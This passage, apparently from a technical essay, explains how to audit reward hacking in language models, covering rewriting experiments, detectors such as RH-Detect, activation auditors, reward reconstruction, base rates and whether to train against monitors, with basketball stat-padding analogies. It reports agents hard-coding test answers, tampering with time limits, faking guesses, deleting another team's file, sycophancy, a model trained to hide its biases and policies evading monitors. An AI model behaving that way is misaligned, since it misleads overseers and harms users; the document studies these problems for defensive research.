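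The side effects cancel only if two conditions hold. First, they must be the same, on average, whether the rewriter is adding or removing the feature. If a language model becomes warmer throughout whenever it adds praise, the evaluator will count the extra warmth as an effect of praise. Second, their effect on the reward must not depend on whether the feature is present. If a reward model penalized typing errors more heavily in flattering answers, a rewriter that corrected those errors would change the measured effect of flattery. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimates are correct on average when both conditions hold, but an evaluator has to judge whether they do.

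In the vowel experiment, as the researchers added more typing errors, the simple comparison and the single rewrite showed a larger and larger penalty for vowels, while the double rewrite stayed near zero. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a program that classifies text as positive or negative, and tested whether length affected its score. They changed the sample until every long review was positive and every short one negative. The simple comparison then showed a large effect of length. The single rewrite stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double rewrite hardly moved.

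The method also changed the results for several leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did, and a smaller effect for positive sentiment. Some of what looks like a preference for length may therefore be a preference for other things that long answers tend to contain. Reber and colleagues also compared a reward model called FsfairX with one that NCSOFT had designed to correct its biases, including length. The correction reduced the length bias less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have created a penalty for complexity. Fein and colleagues later found a similar problem in reward models whose developers had overcorrected for length.

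Rewriting is cheap enough for routine use. Two rewrites each of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. But someone should read a sample of the rewrites. When a response was itself a question, the rewriter often answered it instead of rewriting it, until the researchers told it not to. The rewriter also produced nonsense when asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative. Because the original had no clear sentiment to reverse, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square".

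Length needs particular care because shortening an answer may remove information, and lengthening it again may add different information. The rewriter should therefore be instructed to add or remove words without changing the information, and someone should check the facts in both versions.

### Editing the assistant's answers

The developer in the invented example can now test praise and length separately. For the first test, suppose new answers that open with praise have an average reward of 2.5. A language model rewrites them without the praise, and the average falls to 1.7. The model then puts praise back, and the average rises to 2.6.

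A single rewrite would put the effect of praise at 2.5 − 1.7 = 0.8. The double rewrite gives 2.6 − 1.7 = 0.9, because the language model's tidying had added 0.1 to both rewritten versions. Praise became 50 percentage points more common during training, so it accounts for

0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45

of the increase in mean reward.

The second test removes words without removing content or changing the tone. The developer leaves the praise in place to avoid counting the same words twice. The new answers can lose 100 of their 320 words this way, which lowers their reward by 0.40 after the same correction for side effects. The old answers can lose only 10 of their 200 words, which lowers their reward by 0.05. Training therefore added 90 words of padding, which raised the reward by 0.35.

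| Feature | Credit from the regression | Credit from editing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening praise | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Most of the difference comes from length. Training added 120 words per answer, and the regression estimate assigns 0.5 per 100 words to all of them. The editor had to keep 30 of those words because they carried content, which accounts for 0.15 of the difference. The estimate for the other 90 words is 0.45, but removing them lowered the score by only 0.35. That gap of 0.10 probably comes from an unlisted feature, such as a confident tone, that the edit did not change. The smaller gap for praise may have a similar cause, if flattering answers also tended to be warmer throughout.

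The edits show that praise and padding leave 0.40 of the gain unexplained, and correctness accounts for only 0.03 of that. The regression left only 0.07 unexplained because it attributed other effects to length and praise. The remaining 0.37 could come from useful explanations, clearer writing or a more confident tone. The developer can test confidence next by having the language model add and remove expressions of certainty without changing the facts.

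The developer should also remove praise and padding together, in case their effects overlap. Suppose removing praise alone lowers the 1.2 gain by 0.45, and removing padding alone lowers it by 0.35. If removing both leaves a gain of 0.4, the separate effects add up. If it leaves 0.2, the effects overlap, because the gain has fallen by 1.0, more than the separate drops combined. The Shapley value for praise would then be 0.55, the average of the 0.45 drop when it is removed first and the 0.65 drop when it is removed second. The value for padding would be 0.45.

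An effect of 0.9 on the score doesn't by itself establish why praise became so common. Reber and colleagues point out that their method measures a reward model's sensitivity to a feature and not how a policy trained on it will behave. The formula that Lambert derived for the best policy under a drift penalty gives a rough check. The share of answers with praise rose from 10% to 60%, which multiplied the odds by 13.5. If training reached that best policy and praise varied independently of everything else, an effect of 0.9 would produce this rise when β is

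0.9 / log 13.5 ≈ 0.35

The developer knows the value of β used in training. If it was 1, the formula predicts that only about 21% of answers would open with praise, so something else must also have made these openings more common, perhaps another rewarded feature that often appears with them.

Whether the 0.80 is exploitation depends on the reference outcome. Praise and padding might still help some users, for example by encouraging a nervous beginner or repeating an important warning. The developer can give experts the edited and unedited versions of the same answers, without saying which is which, and ask which is more useful. If the experts find the edited answers at least as useful, two-thirds of the gain in reward came from features that didn't make the answers better.

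## Detectors that read the response or the reward model's internals

Editing answers shows what a feature adds to the reward, but deciding whether an answer is an exploit takes several rewrites and an expert's opinion. A developer with thousands of answers to check would prefer a detector that can classify each one without either.

Some detectors read the response itself, much as coaches review film. The film of Antetokounmpo's tenth rebound showed the score, the clock and the deliberate miss, so nobody needed a regression to judge it. An evaluator has the full text of every response, and a language model can read far more of it than a person can. Other detectors examine the numbers that a reward model calculates while producing a score. Sport has no equivalent, since van Bommel and Bornn could study scorekeepers' decisions but not the thinking behind them.

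### Language models as film reviewers

*RH-Detect*, released in October 2026, combines eleven public datasets totalling 92,761 rows and sorts the behaviour in them into six types. Three are style gaming, sycophancy and reward tampering. Evaluation gaming means passing an automatic check without doing the task, for example by writing the expected answers into a program. Environment exploitation means interfering with the system that runs the check, for example by changing a time limit. Deception includes hiding how a result was obtained, as when an agent playing a word game reads the answer from a file and then invents plausible guesses.

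The researchers tested six inexpensive language models on 5,021 cases from six of the datasets. Each case had a prompt and one response, and about half the responses were hacks. The models, which had no special training, read each transcript and gave a probability from 0 to 100 that it showed reward hacking.

The main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, reached 0.962.

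Unlike AUROC, accuracy and the false-positive rate (the share of clean responses that the detector flags) depend on the score threshold for flagging a response. The table uses a threshold of 50. It leaves out Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before the researchers finished.

| Detector | AUROC | False-positive rate | Accuracy on tool-use data | Accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
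| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The tool-use data come from two datasets of long transcripts in which an AI agent works through a task with software tools. The four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these, mainly because the share of hacks they caught fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points. Tool use may not be the cause, because these transcripts also differed from the others in length, subject and how their creators labelled them.

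Combining datasets can inflate a detector's AUROC. If one dataset has obvious hacks and another has obviously clean responses, a detector can rank many pairs correctly without performing well on either dataset. Calculating AUROC separately for each dataset and averaging the results lowers Qwen 3.5 Flash's score to 0.943, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ranks first at 0.951.

A detector's performance also depends on whether the responses it reads include their written reasoning. Removing that reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a sample of 800 cases, but raised the AUROC of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849 on a larger set. An evaluator should therefore test a detector on transcripts in the exact form it will receive in use.

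### Why style gaming is easier to spot in a benchmark

Style gaming is the benchmark's closest equivalent to stat padding. In one example, a recommendation letter is scored partly on how many positive words it contains, and the model writing it adds superlatives where it should have given evidence. The four strongest detectors correctly classified 91% to 95% of the style cases.

These detectors would probably do worse on ordinary reward model exploitation. Many of the style cases come from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset whose prompts state the flawed metric. A reader who knows that a letter earns points for positive words can easily recognize unnecessary superlatives as an attempt to raise the score. The invented assistant's users don't mention a metric, so a detector can't determine from "Great question!" at the start of an answer that the reward model favours praise. The developer could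 supply that information, but only after finding the bias by other means.

The six detectors also weren't tested on sycophancy, which appears only in the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. A detector can do well on one format and fail on another. After the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to detect hacks in the multiple-choice questions, it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on new questions of that kind, but its AUROC on free-form responses fell from 0.783 to 0.492, no better than guessing.

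Some exploitation isn't visible in a single response, such as the habit of beginning replies with "Okay" that Baldo and colleagues found. Similarly, a coach would suspect a player of leaving his opponent unguarded to collect uncontested rebounds only after seeing a season's worth of them.

### Reading the reward model's activations

A reward model converts a response into many internal numbers, called activations, and combines the final set into one score. Two responses can get the same score for different reasons, so the activations may contain information that the score doesn't. Adversarial Reward Auditing, a method from Beigi and colleagues, uses a small neural network called the auditor as its detector. The auditor reads the reward model's final activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuine.

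The auditor learns from examples of exploits. To produce them, the researchers train another language model, the hacker, to raise its reward while avoiding detection. As the hacker finds new exploits, they retrain the auditor on its output. Some of the hacker's responses score highly because they are good, so the researchers need a filter to pick out the likely exploits.

The filter compares the hacker's response with a pair of responses to the same prompt that people have already ranked. Let h_w, h_l and h_h be the activations for the preferred, rejected and hacker's responses, and R_w, R_l and R_h their rewards. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the filter calculates

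u = (h_w − h_l) / ‖h_w − h_l‖

C = u · (h_h − h_l) / ‖h_h − h_l‖

G = max(0, (R_h − R_w) / |R_w − R_l|)

S = (1 − C) · G

Here u is the direction in which the activations change from the rejected response to the preferred one. C is 1 if the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in exactly that direction, 0 if the two directions are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. G is the hacker's reward minus the preferred response's reward, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. S is therefore large when a response scores much higher than the preferred one but doesn't resemble the kind of improvement that people chose.

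Suppose the rejected response has a reward of 1, the preferred response has 2 and the hacker's response has 3.5, so G is 1.5. If C is 0.9, S is 0.15 and the hacker's response is probably a real improvement. If C is 0.2, S is 1.2 and the response becomes a training example of an exploit.

Most of the filter's value comes from G. Auditors trained with the full formula averaged an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.78 using only G, 0.70 using only the direction and 0.58 using randomly chosen examples. The full auditor still reached 0.79 on a test built so that exploits pointed in the preferred direction and genuine responses didn't. It therefore hadn't merely learned to measure that direction.

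In another test, the researchers chose 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, so the reward was almost useless for telling them apart. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave average ratings of 0.78 and 0.34. The auditor's averages were 0.89 and 0.21. This wider gap supports the idea that the activations contain additional evidence.

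The auditor's error rates are harder to interpret because they don't match its AUROC. For Llama-3.1-8B, it misjudged between 4% and 9% of the responses in each group, but its AUROC was only 0.79 for length and 0.84 for code. Its error rates for length, 4.4% in one group and 6.8% in the other, imply an AUROC of at least 0.89. The two sets of figures must therefore come from different responses or different models, and an evaluator should plan for the weaker results.

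The researchers then tested whether the auditor's judgements were good enough to use in training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B again, reducing each response's reward according to how suspicious the auditor rated it.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary reward | Reward reduced by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 36.4% |
| Average summary length | 142 tokens | 341 tokens | 157 tokens |
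| Code-gaming rate | 3.8% | 56.9% | 18.4% |

Helpfulness was slightly lower than under the ordinary reward (78.6 compared with 79.2), and the summaries and programs were slightly better. The auditor evidently detected enough exploits to remove most of the incentive for them, though training against a detector can also teach a policy to evade it.

An auditor trained on one kind of exploit doesn't always detect another. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, the AUROC was still 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test involved code, the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62.

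The filter would probably miss the invented assistant's praise. Both reward models the developer tested favoured praise, which suggests that the people whose judgements trained them liked it too. If so, the preferred responses often contain praise, and adding it moves a response in the preferred direction. With C at 0.8 and G at 0.5, S would be only 0.1. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss exploits of this kind and faults in the preference data.

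### Reconstructing the reward from behaviour

An outside evaluator may have no access to the reward model. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the policy's behaviour, using only its responses from before and after training and a few known exploits.

The method reverses the formula that Lambert derived for the best policy under a drift penalty. If training multiplied each response's probability by exp(R/β) and rescaled the results, then

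R(x, y) = β · [log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x)] + constant

where the constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. The more training increased a response's probability, the higher its reward must have been. The developer in the invented example used the same relationship in the other direction, to work out β from the effect of praise.

Calculating the constant would require a sum over every possible response. To avoid this, the researchers train a new network to score five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained policy and four from the original model, and to identify which one came from the trained policy. The constant cancels out in this comparison, and the network's scores are the reconstructed reward.

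A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then breaks the reconstructed reward into features, only a few of which are active in any one response:

R ≈ c + ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + …

where f is how strongly a feature is present and ω is how much it adds to the reward. This resembles the regression on response features, except that the network finds the features itself and someone has to work out afterwards what each one means. Beigi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the passages that activated each suspicious feature most strongly and asked it to describe what they had in common.

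To decide which features are suspicious, the researchers use a set of known exploits. For each feature i they calculate

H_i = (average contribution in known exploits − average contribution in general) / standard deviation in general

They flag a feature if it raises the reward in the known exploits and its H_i is above 2. Suppose a feature usually adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.5 in the known exploits. Its H_i is 3, so they would flag it. They wouldn't flag a feature for correct facts that added the same amount everywhere, even if it added more reward than any other feature. A response's exploitation score is the total contribution of its flagged features.

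The researchers tested the reconstruction on five reward models whose true scores they knew. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Different rewards can produce the same policy, so a reconstructed reward that explains the policy's behaviour perfectly may still differ from the true one.

The exploitation score detected wordy exploits with an AUROC of 0.88. A simple rule based on length reached 0.79, so it achieved most of the improvement over guessing without any reconstruction. The method helped more with needless refusals, where its AUROC was 0.86 and the simple rule's was 0.63. It also gave a more detailed picture of the wordiness, with 22 flagged features that fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists.

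Its main limitation is that it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled exploits. Evaluators can't label a kind of exploit they have never seen, so the method is better at explaining known problems than at finding new ones. The result also depends on which examples the developer chooses. If the examples of flattery all happened to be answers to beginners, the method might flag the simple explanations that beginners need.

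### A model trained to hide its biases

A policy might also conceal what it has learned. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a 2025 auditing exercise in which Marks and colleagues deliberately created this situation. They trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained it to hide them. Researchers had to discover the model's hidden objective. One of the beliefs was that reward models score recipes higher if they include chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Another was that they penalize a certain kind of data type in the programming language Kotlin.

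The exercise gave auditors a complete list of the right answers, which real policies don't provide. The biases were also much stranger than a preference for long answers, which may have made them easier to notice.

*Diff Mining* looks for such traces by comparing the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after training. Applied to the model from the exercise, it ranked "Kotlin" and "chocolate" among the tokens most strongly associated with the change. Several other top tokens were forms of "AI", which pointed to the theme that connected the biases. An evaluator can't learn from the list why a word became more likely, but can use it to decide what to test. After seeing "chocolate", for example, they could ask for recipes in which chocolate makes no sense.

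### How many flags are right

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time it raises a flag, if exploits are rare enough. Let p be the share of responses that are exploits, d the share of exploits that the detector flags and f its false-positive rate. The share of flags that are right is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

In *RH-Detect*, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had a false-positive rate of 2.2%. Its accuracy implies that it caught about 89% of the hacks, so 90% is a reasonable value for d.

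Recent tests of AI agents show how widely p can vary. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

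| In 10,000 runs | If 0.8% are cheating | If 50.9% are cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs flagged | 72 | 4,581 |
| Honest runs flagged | 218 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 98% |

The same detector produced both columns, but its flags are almost always right for Grok 4.7 and wrong three times out of four for GPT-6.2 Astra, so checking it on one model doesn't show how reliable its flags will be on another. Film review has the same weakness. Lusher and colleagues found a surplus of 20- and 21-point games that made up only about 0.1% of their records. If those were the only padded games, a reviewer with this detector's error rates would be right in about one of every 25 flags.

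*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary, or reaches a goal in a way that undermines the goal. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. On the tool-use data in *RH-Detect*, the closest match to such cases, the published differences imply that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught only about 66% of hacks, with a false-positive rate near 1%. If 0.8% of runs were cheating, about 30% of its flags would be right, and it would miss a third of the cheating. This calculation mixes two sources, and the agents' runs probably differ from the benchmark's cases.

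The rate can also differ within a single system. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. With d at 90% and f at 2.2%, about 97% of flags would be right in the first group but fewer than half in the second.

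False alarms distort totals as well as individual verdicts. At a true rate of 0.8%, the detector would flag 2.9% of runs, which makes cheating look more than three times as common as it is. An evaluator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this:

estimated share of exploits = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

Here that gives (2.9% − 2.2%) / (90% − 2.2%), or 0.8%. When exploits are rare, a small error in f makes the estimate badly wrong. If the true false-positive rate were 2.7%, the same 2.9% would mean only about 0.2% of runs contained exploits.

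A second check on the flagged cases helps a great deal. If another detector with the same error rates reviewed the flags in the 0.8% case, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 93% of the flags it confirmed would be right. Two language models are likely to share some mistakes, just as reward models do, so human reviewers are a better choice, and 290 flags from 10,000 runs are few enough for them to read. When NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed agent transcripts for cheating, it had people confirm every successful case it reported.

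People who review only a detector's flags can't find the exploits it missed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) adjusted its automatic monitor several times to reduce false positives. It then ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. The institute describes its published cheating rates as lower bounds.

Evaluators can also focus on high-scoring responses, where exploits are common. Beigi and colleagues counted 74 sycophantic exploits and 32 genuine responses among Llama-3.1-8B's highest-scoring responses after ordinary training. For code, they counted 303 exploits and 2 genuine responses. A flag on a high-scoring response is therefore much more likely to be right than a flag on an average one, at least for a policy that has already learned to exploit its reward model.

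### Running a detector on the assistant

The developer in the invented example can measure a detector's error rates with the edited answers from the previous test. Suppose experts found 200 answers with praise and padding no more useful than the edited versions without them. A language model used as a detector flags 12% of the originals and 3% of the edited versions. It therefore detects 12% of this kind of exploitation, far below the 90% in the earlier calculation, because a compliment and some extra words look harmless.

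The detector then reads 1,000 of the assistant's new answers and flags 9%. The corrected estimate is

(9% − 3%) / (12% − 3%) ≈ 67%

so about two-thirds of the new answers would contain this kind of exploitation. But the standard error is about 20 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 27% to beyond 100%. Simply counting the answers that open with praise gives 60%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. For a habit that is mild, common and already known, a detector adds almost nothing.

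It may be more useful for exploits that nobody has thought of. Suppose the developer reads the 90 flagged answers and finds that 15 of them cite sources that don't exist. The regression had no column for invented citations, and none of the edits removed them. The developer can now delete the citations and score the answers again. Even if the citations added 3 points to each answer, 15 answers in 1,000 would raise the mean reward by only 0.045, a small part of the 0.37 that the edits left unexplained. Invented citations would still leave users worse off, and further training could make them common.

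## Judging whether the audit can be trusted

The developer in the invented example has several audit measures whose results differ. Praise and length account for 1.10 of the 1.2 gain according to the regression, but 0.80 according to the edits. The detector's estimate of how many answers exploit the reward model is too uncertain to be much use. The developer should find out how far to trust each figure before changing the training because of it.

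Basketball analysts have this problem with their own statistics, including RAPM, whose rankings are noisy. *Meta-Analytics* (Franks, D'Amour and colleagues, 2016) introduces three tests for judging the statistics themselves. The paper treats a player's figure for a season as a mixture of skill, context (such as the quality of his teammates) and chance.

### Discrimination, stability and independence

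Discrimination is the share of the variation between players in one season that reflects real differences and not chance:

discrimination = 1 − (average sampling variance) / (variance between players)

Sampling variance describes how much a player's statistic would change if he replayed the same season with different luck. Franks and colleagues estimated it with the bootstrap. For each team, they drew games at random from the season, putting each game back after drawing it, so some games appeared several times and others not at all. They then recalculated every player's season statistics from the drawn games. They repeated this many times and used the variance of each statistic across the draws as the estimate of its sampling variance.

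Stability measures how well a player's figure persists from season to season, after subtracting the part due to chance:

stability = 1 − (average variance between a player's seasons − sampling variance) / (total variance − sampling variance)

The total variance covers all players and seasons together. Stability is 1 if every player's figure stays the same from year to year, and 0 if a player's figures vary over the years as much as figures vary across the whole league.

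Independence is the share of a statistic's variation that the other statistics can't explain. Franks and colleagues first convert all the statistics to a common normal scale, because some are percentages and others are counts. Then

independence = 1 − cᵀC⁻¹c

where c lists the statistic's correlations with the others, and C holds the others' correlations with one another. With only one other statistic, this is 1 minus the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 gives an independence of 0.19.

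### Reliable statistics that players can still pad

Franks and colleagues applied the tests to 70 NBA statistics from 2000 onwards. Rebounds, blocks and assists scored highly on both discrimination and stability, largely because they reflect a player's position. Centres collect more rebounds than guards every year. Among centres alone, rebounds and blocks are less discriminating and less stable.

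Three-point percentage came last on both tests. More than half of the variation between players in a season was due to chance, since most players' true percentages are close together. Pulling each player's figure towards his career average improved both scores. Free-throw percentage didn't separate players well within a season but was very stable over time, probably because teammates and tactics have no effect on it.

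The results for plus-minus measures are mixed. Box plus-minus was moderately more reliable than other overall ratings that don't depend on playing time, but it estimates a player's effect on the margin from his box-score statistics, not from the margin while he is on the court. In hockey, ordinary plus-minus did a poor job of distinguishing between players because teams score so few goals, and analysts usually count shot attempts instead. A statistic based on the result may be closer to what a team wants, but it needs more data.

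Many of the 70 statistics also overlap. Steals were among the most distinctive, with an independence of about 0.40. A single factor explained about three-quarters of the variation in five measures of overall ability, including PER, box plus-minus and points. If all five rank the same player higher, that is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measures.

None of these tests detects padding. Rebounds did well on two of them, yet Antetokounmpo could pad his rebounds with a deliberate miss. If a player pads his total every season, it will be stable. Franks and colleagues make a similar point with a player's birthplace zip code, which would score perfectly on all three tests but is useless for judging his value. They therefore suggest relevance as a fourth test.

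### Crediting the past and predicting the future

How much stability matters depends on the decision. Franks and colleagues distinguish attribution (crediting a player for past results) from acquisition (deciding whether to sign or keep him). Voters choosing the season's most valuable player don't need to consider whether he can repeat his performance or how much of it was luck. But a team offering him a contract needs to separate his own ability from luck and the help of his old teammates.

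Auditors face two similar questions. The first is whether a reward gain was real, which is a matter of attribution because it concerns a policy that already exists. If a lucky training seed (the number that sets the random choices in a training run) produced an unusually good policy, its users still benefit. The second is whether the policy will do well elsewhere, which is closer to acquisition. For that, developers need a measure that stays stable on new kinds of prompts, or across seeds if they plan to repeat the training.

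The match isn't exact, because a player wins an award for the games he played, while the developer cares about the 1,000 test questions only as a sample of what users might ask. Even the answer to the first audit question must therefore allow for sampling error.

### Applying the tests to policies

To use the formulas in an audit, the evaluator replaces players with policies and seasons with prompt sets or training seeds. The bootstrap then draws prompts instead of games, keeping all the answers to a prompt together.

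Suppose the developer calculates one audit measure, the average reward after editing out praise and padding, for a few dozen versions of the assistant. The variance between versions is 0.04 and the average sampling variance is 0.01. The discrimination is

1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75

so three-quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the versions. That doesn't mean the measure can separate any two of them. Each score has a standard error of 0.1, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.14 if their errors are independent. A gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. Doubling the number of prompts would halve the sampling variance to 0.005 and raise the discrimination to 0.86.

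The other 0.03 of the variance is real, but it may not persist across prompt sets. Suppose 0.02 comes from differences between versions that do persist, and 0.01 from versions doing better on some sets than on others. If all the sets are equally difficult, the stability is 0.02/0.03, or 0.67. If the sets also differ in difficulty, with a variance of 0.03, the stability falls to 0.02/0.06, or 0.33, even though the differences between versions haven't changed. To avoid this, the evaluator can subtract each prompt set's average before calculating stability.

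The choice of policies matters as much as the choice of prompts. A measure may easily separate a large model from a tiny one but fail to separate two versions of the same assistant, just as rebounds are less useful for comparing centres with each other. The developer should therefore calculate discrimination on policies similar to the ones they are choosing between.

A handful of policies isn't enough to estimate variance or independence reliably. If the variance of 0.04 came from only three normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true variance would run from about 0.01 to 1.6. Independence is even harder to estimate, because with three policies, any two measures will normally predict a third perfectly. Saved checkpoints from each training run provide more policies, but neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that each adds less information than a separate run would.

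A high independence score can also be misleading, since random numbers are independent of everything. Their discrimination score would be near zero, so the evaluator should look at both scores. Average answer length, by contrast, would probably discriminate well between policies and stay stable, but it doesn't measure quality.

### Predicting results on new data

The best test of a measure's relevance is whether it predicts the reference outcome on data not used to build it. Sill tested RAPM this way and included a simple baseline. An evaluator should include one too, because a complicated audit measure may be worse than none.

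The developer can now refine the earlier plan to have experts compare the old and new answers. The Bradley–Terry calculation predicted that experts would prefer the new answers 77% of the time if the full gain is real, and it gives lower rates if only part of the gain is real.

| Assumption | Real gain | Experts who should prefer the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of the reward gain is real | 1.20 | 77% |
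| Everything except praise and padding is real | 0.40 | 60% |
| Only the gain from correct answers is real | 0.03 | 51% |

With 400 questions that the developer hasn't used before, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell the three predictions apart. A result of 59% would support the edits and suggest that most of the unexplained 0.37 was a real improvement. A result of 52% would suggest that the policy has other exploits the audit missed. The developer should write the predictions down first, and hide any praise that opens an answer so that the experts don't see it. Repeating the comparison on a subject missing from the training prompts would help answer the second audit question.

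*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests a cheap audit measure against a more expensive one in much this way. The measure needs no judge. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the scoring criteria in view, and the researchers calculate how probable the same policy finds those responses without the criteria:

gap = average per token of [log probability without the criteria − log probability with them]

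A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the criteria. In four training runs, the gap's correlation with the score from the panel of three stronger judges ranged from 0.91 to 0.97.

Two curves that both rise early in training will be highly correlated anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so a developer watching only that score would have had no reason to stop. The policy trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

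The gap would get a low independence score because it follows the panel's results so closely. It is therefore a useful substitute when the panel is too expensive, but a poor check on the panel's results.

### Repairing a statistic that discouraged useful shots

Even a measure that passes all these tests can change people's behaviour once they have a reason to care about it, as three-point percentage did in the NBA. When a quarter is about to end, a player may only have time to throw the ball at the basket from his own half, a shot known as a heave. The team risks almost nothing, since the opponents have no time left to respond. CBS Sports' *NBA to count missed end-of-quarter heaves as team field goals* reports that players made 25 of 640 heaves in 2024–25. At three points each, a heave was worth about 0.12 points to the team on average.

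Each missed heave lowered the player's shooting percentage, and CBS Sports notes that some contracts include bonuses tied to that figure. Some players held on to the ball or deliberately shot just after the buzzer. Kevin Durant attempted only nine heaves in 17 seasons, according to Yardbarker's *New NBA 'heave' rule rewards stars who don't pad stats* (2025). This reverses the usual stat padding, because players protected their numbers by avoiding shots that could have helped their teams.

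The league changed the statistic for the 2025–26 season so that a missed heave counts against the team and not the player, according to an Associated Press report in the Lethbridge Herald (2025). The rule applies only to shots taken in the last three seconds of one of the first three quarters, from at least 36 feet, on a play that began in the team's own half.

Tim Cato, writing for DNVR, compared the two seasons through the end of November. Attempts rose from 151 to 294, and successful heaves from 3 to 7. Chance alone would hardly ever produce such an increase in attempts. Other things may have changed between the seasons, but a trial of the rule in the NBA's development league the year before had produced a 44% rise. Players also told Cato that they no longer had to worry about their percentages. The direct benefit was only 12 points across the entire league, from four extra baskets.

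The change also made the statistic a better guide to shooting skill. Nikola Jokić took the most heaves in 2024–25 and made 2 of 22. According to Yardbarker, leaving out those misses would raise his three-point percentage from 41.7% to 44.3%.

Richard Jefferson, a former player, objected that successful heaves still count for the player while misses don't, as CBS Sports reported. A heave can therefore only raise a player's shooting percentage, and someone standing just inside 36 feet may have a reason to step back, though the narrow definition of a heave limits how often this can happen. Repairing a measure can also remove evidence that evaluators had been using. The journalist Zach Lowe disliked losing the old evidence about which players put winning ahead of their statistics.

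Reward models can discourage useful behaviour in the same way, as Fein and colleagues found with honest expressions of doubt. A developer could retrain the reward model on pairs in which the honestly uncertain answer wins. To avoid an imbalance like the one Jefferson noticed, the training data should also include pairs in which an answer that expresses doubt for no good reason loses.

### Arguments for and against training on an audit measure

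A developer can also make an audit measure part of the reward, for example by subtracting points whenever a detector flags a response. Beigi and colleagues showed with their auditor that this can work well against known exploits. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay about monitors that read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defending the practice more broadly. He argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular measure is safe to train on.

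The argument against training on the measure is that a policy can learn to satisfy it without giving up the exploit. Any exploits that survive will then be ones the measure can't detect, so a good score will no longer be a reason to think the policy is free of them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) assumes that a score used in training will rise, and so doesn't treat the rise alone as evidence of real improvement.

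Recent experiments support both sides. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it held up during training, although better-designed monitors reduced reward hacking to its original level in some cases. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, changed only the training seed and got the same reassuring reading from policies that rarely exploited the task and policies that almost always did.

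In that second experiment, the measure had lost its discrimination. An evaluator who calculated discrimination before training and relied on it afterwards would have been badly misled, so evaluators need to repeat the test on the trained policies and separately check what those policies do.

### Why some measures should stay out of training

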